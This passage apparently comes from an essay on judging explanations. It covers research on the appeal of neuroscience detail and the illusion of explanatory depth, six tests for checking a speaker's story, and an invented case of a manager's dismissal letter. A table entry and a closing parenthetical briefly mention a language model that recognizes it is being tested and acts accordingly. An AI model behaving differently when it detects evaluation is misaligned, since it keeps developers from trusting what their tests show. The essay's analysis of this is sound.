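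The philosopher Carl Craver makes a related argument about biology in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He distinguishes accounts of how something could work from accounts of how it actually does. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that closely reproduced the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre, but they warned readers not to take the fit as proof that the equations described what was happening in the membrane. In Craver's view, the equations didn't fully explain the pulse until biologists found the channels that let sodium and potassium through. Knowing about the channels also lets someone predict what pufferfish poison, which blocks the sodium channels, will do to a nerve. Other philosophers think the equations had already explained a good deal. Either way, knowing the parts helps most under conditions nobody has yet observed.

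### Irrelevant neuroscience

A listener who doesn't know the mechanism may be unable to tell relevant detail in a mechanistic story from padding. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of such padding in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They wrote short descriptions of 18 psychological findings, with a good and a bad explanation of each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact, such as the capital of Connecticut, to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what someone else might not know. The bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.

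Each explanation also came in a version with some neuroscience, in this case that brain scans implicate frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The addition didn't affect the logic, since psychological processes presumably involve the brain somewhere. The researchers had 81 people without special training rate explanations from −3 to +3. Each person saw good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it.

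| Average rating by people without training | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The neuroscience hardly changed ratings of the good explanations, but it moved the bad ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. It had the same effect on how 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience class rated the bad explanations, so a little training didn't protect them. In a third study, irrelevant neuroscience didn't raise 48 experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

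Later work supports the effect but suggests it is smaller and less consistent. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, had 430 people online rate up to four explanations each. As before, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But they found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, and ratings depended roughly as much on which finding was being explained as on the quality of the explanation. In their classroom experiment, 887 students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, and the good explanation without neuroscience got the highest ratings. A clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students, so the original study's groups of 22 and 48 were rather small.

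Väth and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on people without training. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfied they were than when they gave a jury verdict or judged how convincing something was. So irrelevant neuroscience may affect people's feeling of having understood more than their decisions.

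Brain images, which have a worse reputation, seem to have almost no effect on a text's credibility. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried ten times, with nearly 2,000 people, to repeat a well-known finding that a brain image makes a text more credible. When they combined their results with the original data, the effect was close to zero. In an experiment in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings, but adding an image raised them no further.

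The attraction extends beyond explanations that mention the brain. Väth and colleagues cite work in which explanations from several sciences got higher ratings if they included detail from a more basic science. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, that list more causes, or that give the phenomenon an empty label. A speaker can easily add all of these to a false account.

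### Knowing what a zipper does

People also overestimate how much they know about mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, in a study described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

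Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One likely reason, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, and may feel they understand the speaker once they can use it.

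The drop in ratings is well established. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies of 607 people in total. It is less clear what the drop means. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings of the thing they had explained fell by about 0.3 standard deviations of the changes (calculated from the reported t of −4.62). But ratings of things they hadn't explained fell too. For example, after struggling to explain how a zipper works, people thought they knew less about how snow forms.

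People sometimes give lower ratings the second time they are asked, whatever happens in between, so in two further experiments Meyers and colleagues added a group that explained nothing. Explaining still made people think they knew less about unrelated things. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap.

Asking for every step of an explanation is an easy way to test a speaker. A listener who knows nothing about zippers can ask what happens between the pull of the tab and the closing of the teeth, and a sincere speaker who can't supply the steps will often notice. The test works less well on a respected authority. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may believe a trusted source has given them a deep explanation when it was quite shallow. The test would probably also have failed with the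 shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, because they could have described the knit in more detail.

None of this counts against relevant detail. A listener can tell relevant from irrelevant detail by asking what they would expect to change if the detail were false. If the optic nerve had entered the eye somewhere else, Mariotte's piece of paper would have disappeared from view at a different position. If brain scans had implicated some other circuit in the curse of knowledge, people would still have overestimated how many others know the capital of Connecticut. The listener can set aside detail that makes no difference to what they expect before judging the rest of the story.

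### The tests from the six cases

The people who checked the stories in the six cases had to do without the mechanism, and they used six different tests.

| Test, with a case that used it | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | How a speaker who expects it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring what the teller omitted (paroxetine article) | A fuller record | True facts that change what the audience should conclude | Anything that nobody recorded, or that someone recorded under a misleading name | Keep awkward facts out of writing, or give them a bland label |
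| Checking against an earlier plan (replication paper) | A dated plan that outsiders can read | Measures and reasons that someone chose after seeing the results | Searching that took place before the plan | Write a vague plan, or look at the data first and post the plan afterwards |
| Comparing like cases (Carolyn Wright) | Several similar decisions | Reasons that the speaker applied to some people and not to others | Reasons closely tied to the hidden one, such as reading *Jet* | List so many reasons that no other case matches |
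| Predicting changed cases (language models) | A way to repeat the decision with a detail changed | Stated reasons that make no difference | A false reason that usually accompanies the real one, as low income did in the bank's district | Recognize the test and act as the story implies |
| Comparing stated weights with choices (homes and films) | Dozens of choices whose features someone recorded | Wrong priorities, even if every stated reason counted a little | Influences that nobody thought to list | Follow the stated priorities in small decisions and drop them in the few that matter |
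| Retelling the facts to the opposite conclusion (Dust Bowl) | Only the story and some effort | Conclusions that depend on order and emphasis | False or missing facts that both versions share | Leave out whatever a rival version would need |

A speaker can evade any one of these tests, but evading several is harder because some evasions interfere with others. A prosecutor who lists ten reasons for striking a juror makes it hard to find a juror he kept who fits all ten, but he also makes ten claims that someone can check against the transcript. A manager who keeps his motives out of writing leaves little record to examine, but then he has no dated note to show that he had a good reason all along.

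Vagueness helps a story pass nearly all of these tests. If a manager writes only that Ruth, a packer, "wasn't a good fit", comparing her with other packers can't contradict it. It is probably best to treat a reason that rules nothing out as no reason at all, since nobody can check whether it is true.

### The manager's letter, test by test

The letter to Ruth was specific, so all six tests can be applied to it. The following paragraphs add some invented facts that the tests need.

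With the files open, we can again see the overtime claims and the three punctual packers who also lost their jobs. The obvious defence is still coincidence, but we can now calculate how likely such a coincidence would be. There are 1,140 ways to choose three people from 20. If the claims had nothing to do with his choices, the chance that he would pick exactly the three claimants among the 20 late packers and the three among the 20 punctual ones is 1/(1,140 × 1,140), or about 1 in 1.3 million. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but the claims and the dismissals could still have a common cause. Suppose all six worked nights, when shifts often overran, and the firm was cutting the night shift. Night work might then explain both.

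The earlier plan in this case is the staff handbook, which has long allowed managers to dismiss anyone who is late ten times in a quarter after one warning. Ruth was late eleven times and had her warning, so the letter does well on this test. But the handbook shows only that the manager was allowed to dismiss her for lateness. He ignored her lateness throughout January, she filed her claim on 3 February, and he warned her on 10 February. This timing is suspicious but fairly weak evidence against him, because a manager has to issue a first warning at some point.

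Comparing like cases weakens the manager's story more. Nine packers went over the handbook's limit, and he dismissed only the three who had claimed overtime. Of those he kept, Dev is the closest match to Ruth. He also worked nights, was late 13 times and had his warning in the same week. Several other night packers kept their jobs too, so the common cause no longer looks plausible. The manager replies that Dev packs faster, and that of the three punctual packers he dismissed, one was rude, one slow and one careless. All of this may be true, but he now has at least four reasons for six dismissals, and lateness explains less with each reason he adds.

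Predictions about changed cases are difficult to test here because nobody can rerun the spring without Ruth's claim. The firm could give the manager pairs of invented personnel files that differ only in whether the packer had claimed overtime, and ask whom he would dismiss. But unlike a language model, he would remember the earlier files, guess the purpose after a few, and start choosing the late packers. The firm could instead wait to see what happens to the next punctual packer who files a claim, but that would mean experimenting with someone's job.

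Forty decisions are too few to estimate the manager's priorities with any precision, though a rough version of the method still works. Late and punctual packers had the same odds of dismissal, so the estimated weight of lateness is ln(1) = 0. For claims the formula breaks down, because he kept none of the claimants and dismissed nobody else. A standard fix is to add half a person to each of the four counts, which gives

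ln[(6.5/0.5) / (0.5/34.5)] ≈ 6.8.

With so few people, this means little more than "very large". The calculation also can't distinguish the claims from anything else the six packers shared and the other 34 lacked.

Finally, Ruth can retell the story. Six packers asked for wages that the firm owed them, and by the end of the spring the manager had dismissed all six, including three who had never had a problem with lateness. Every sentence in her version is as true as the manager's letter. The best retelling of his side is that claims went straight to the payroll office, so he didn't know who had filed them. The two versions disagree about a checkable fact. If the payroll system shows that he opened each claim within a day of its arrival, his version is false. If he never saw the claims, they can't have influenced him directly, and Ruth would have to look for someone who did see them and could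 influence him.

If he opened them all, Ruth has a very strong case that she would still have her job if she hadn't claimed. But she still doesn't know whether lateness was a pretext or the manager believes everything he wrote in his letter.

Ordinary evidence, such as an email to a friend, could settle that too. The firm could also show him the comparison with Dev and watch what he does. A manager who had fooled himself might be appalled and ask to take Ruth back, while one who had planned it would be more likely to look for a fifth reason. But a manager who expects this test can act appalled, and if he behaves as a sincere man would whenever anyone might find out, watching him for longer won't help. Only evidence about what went on in his head when he decided could then distinguish the two cases, and nobody can yet read that from a brain scan. (Developers have the same problem with a model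 that may have recognized a test, though they can at least examine its activations.) Ruth can make her case without that evidence, but the firm would need it to decide whether to retrain or dismiss the manager.
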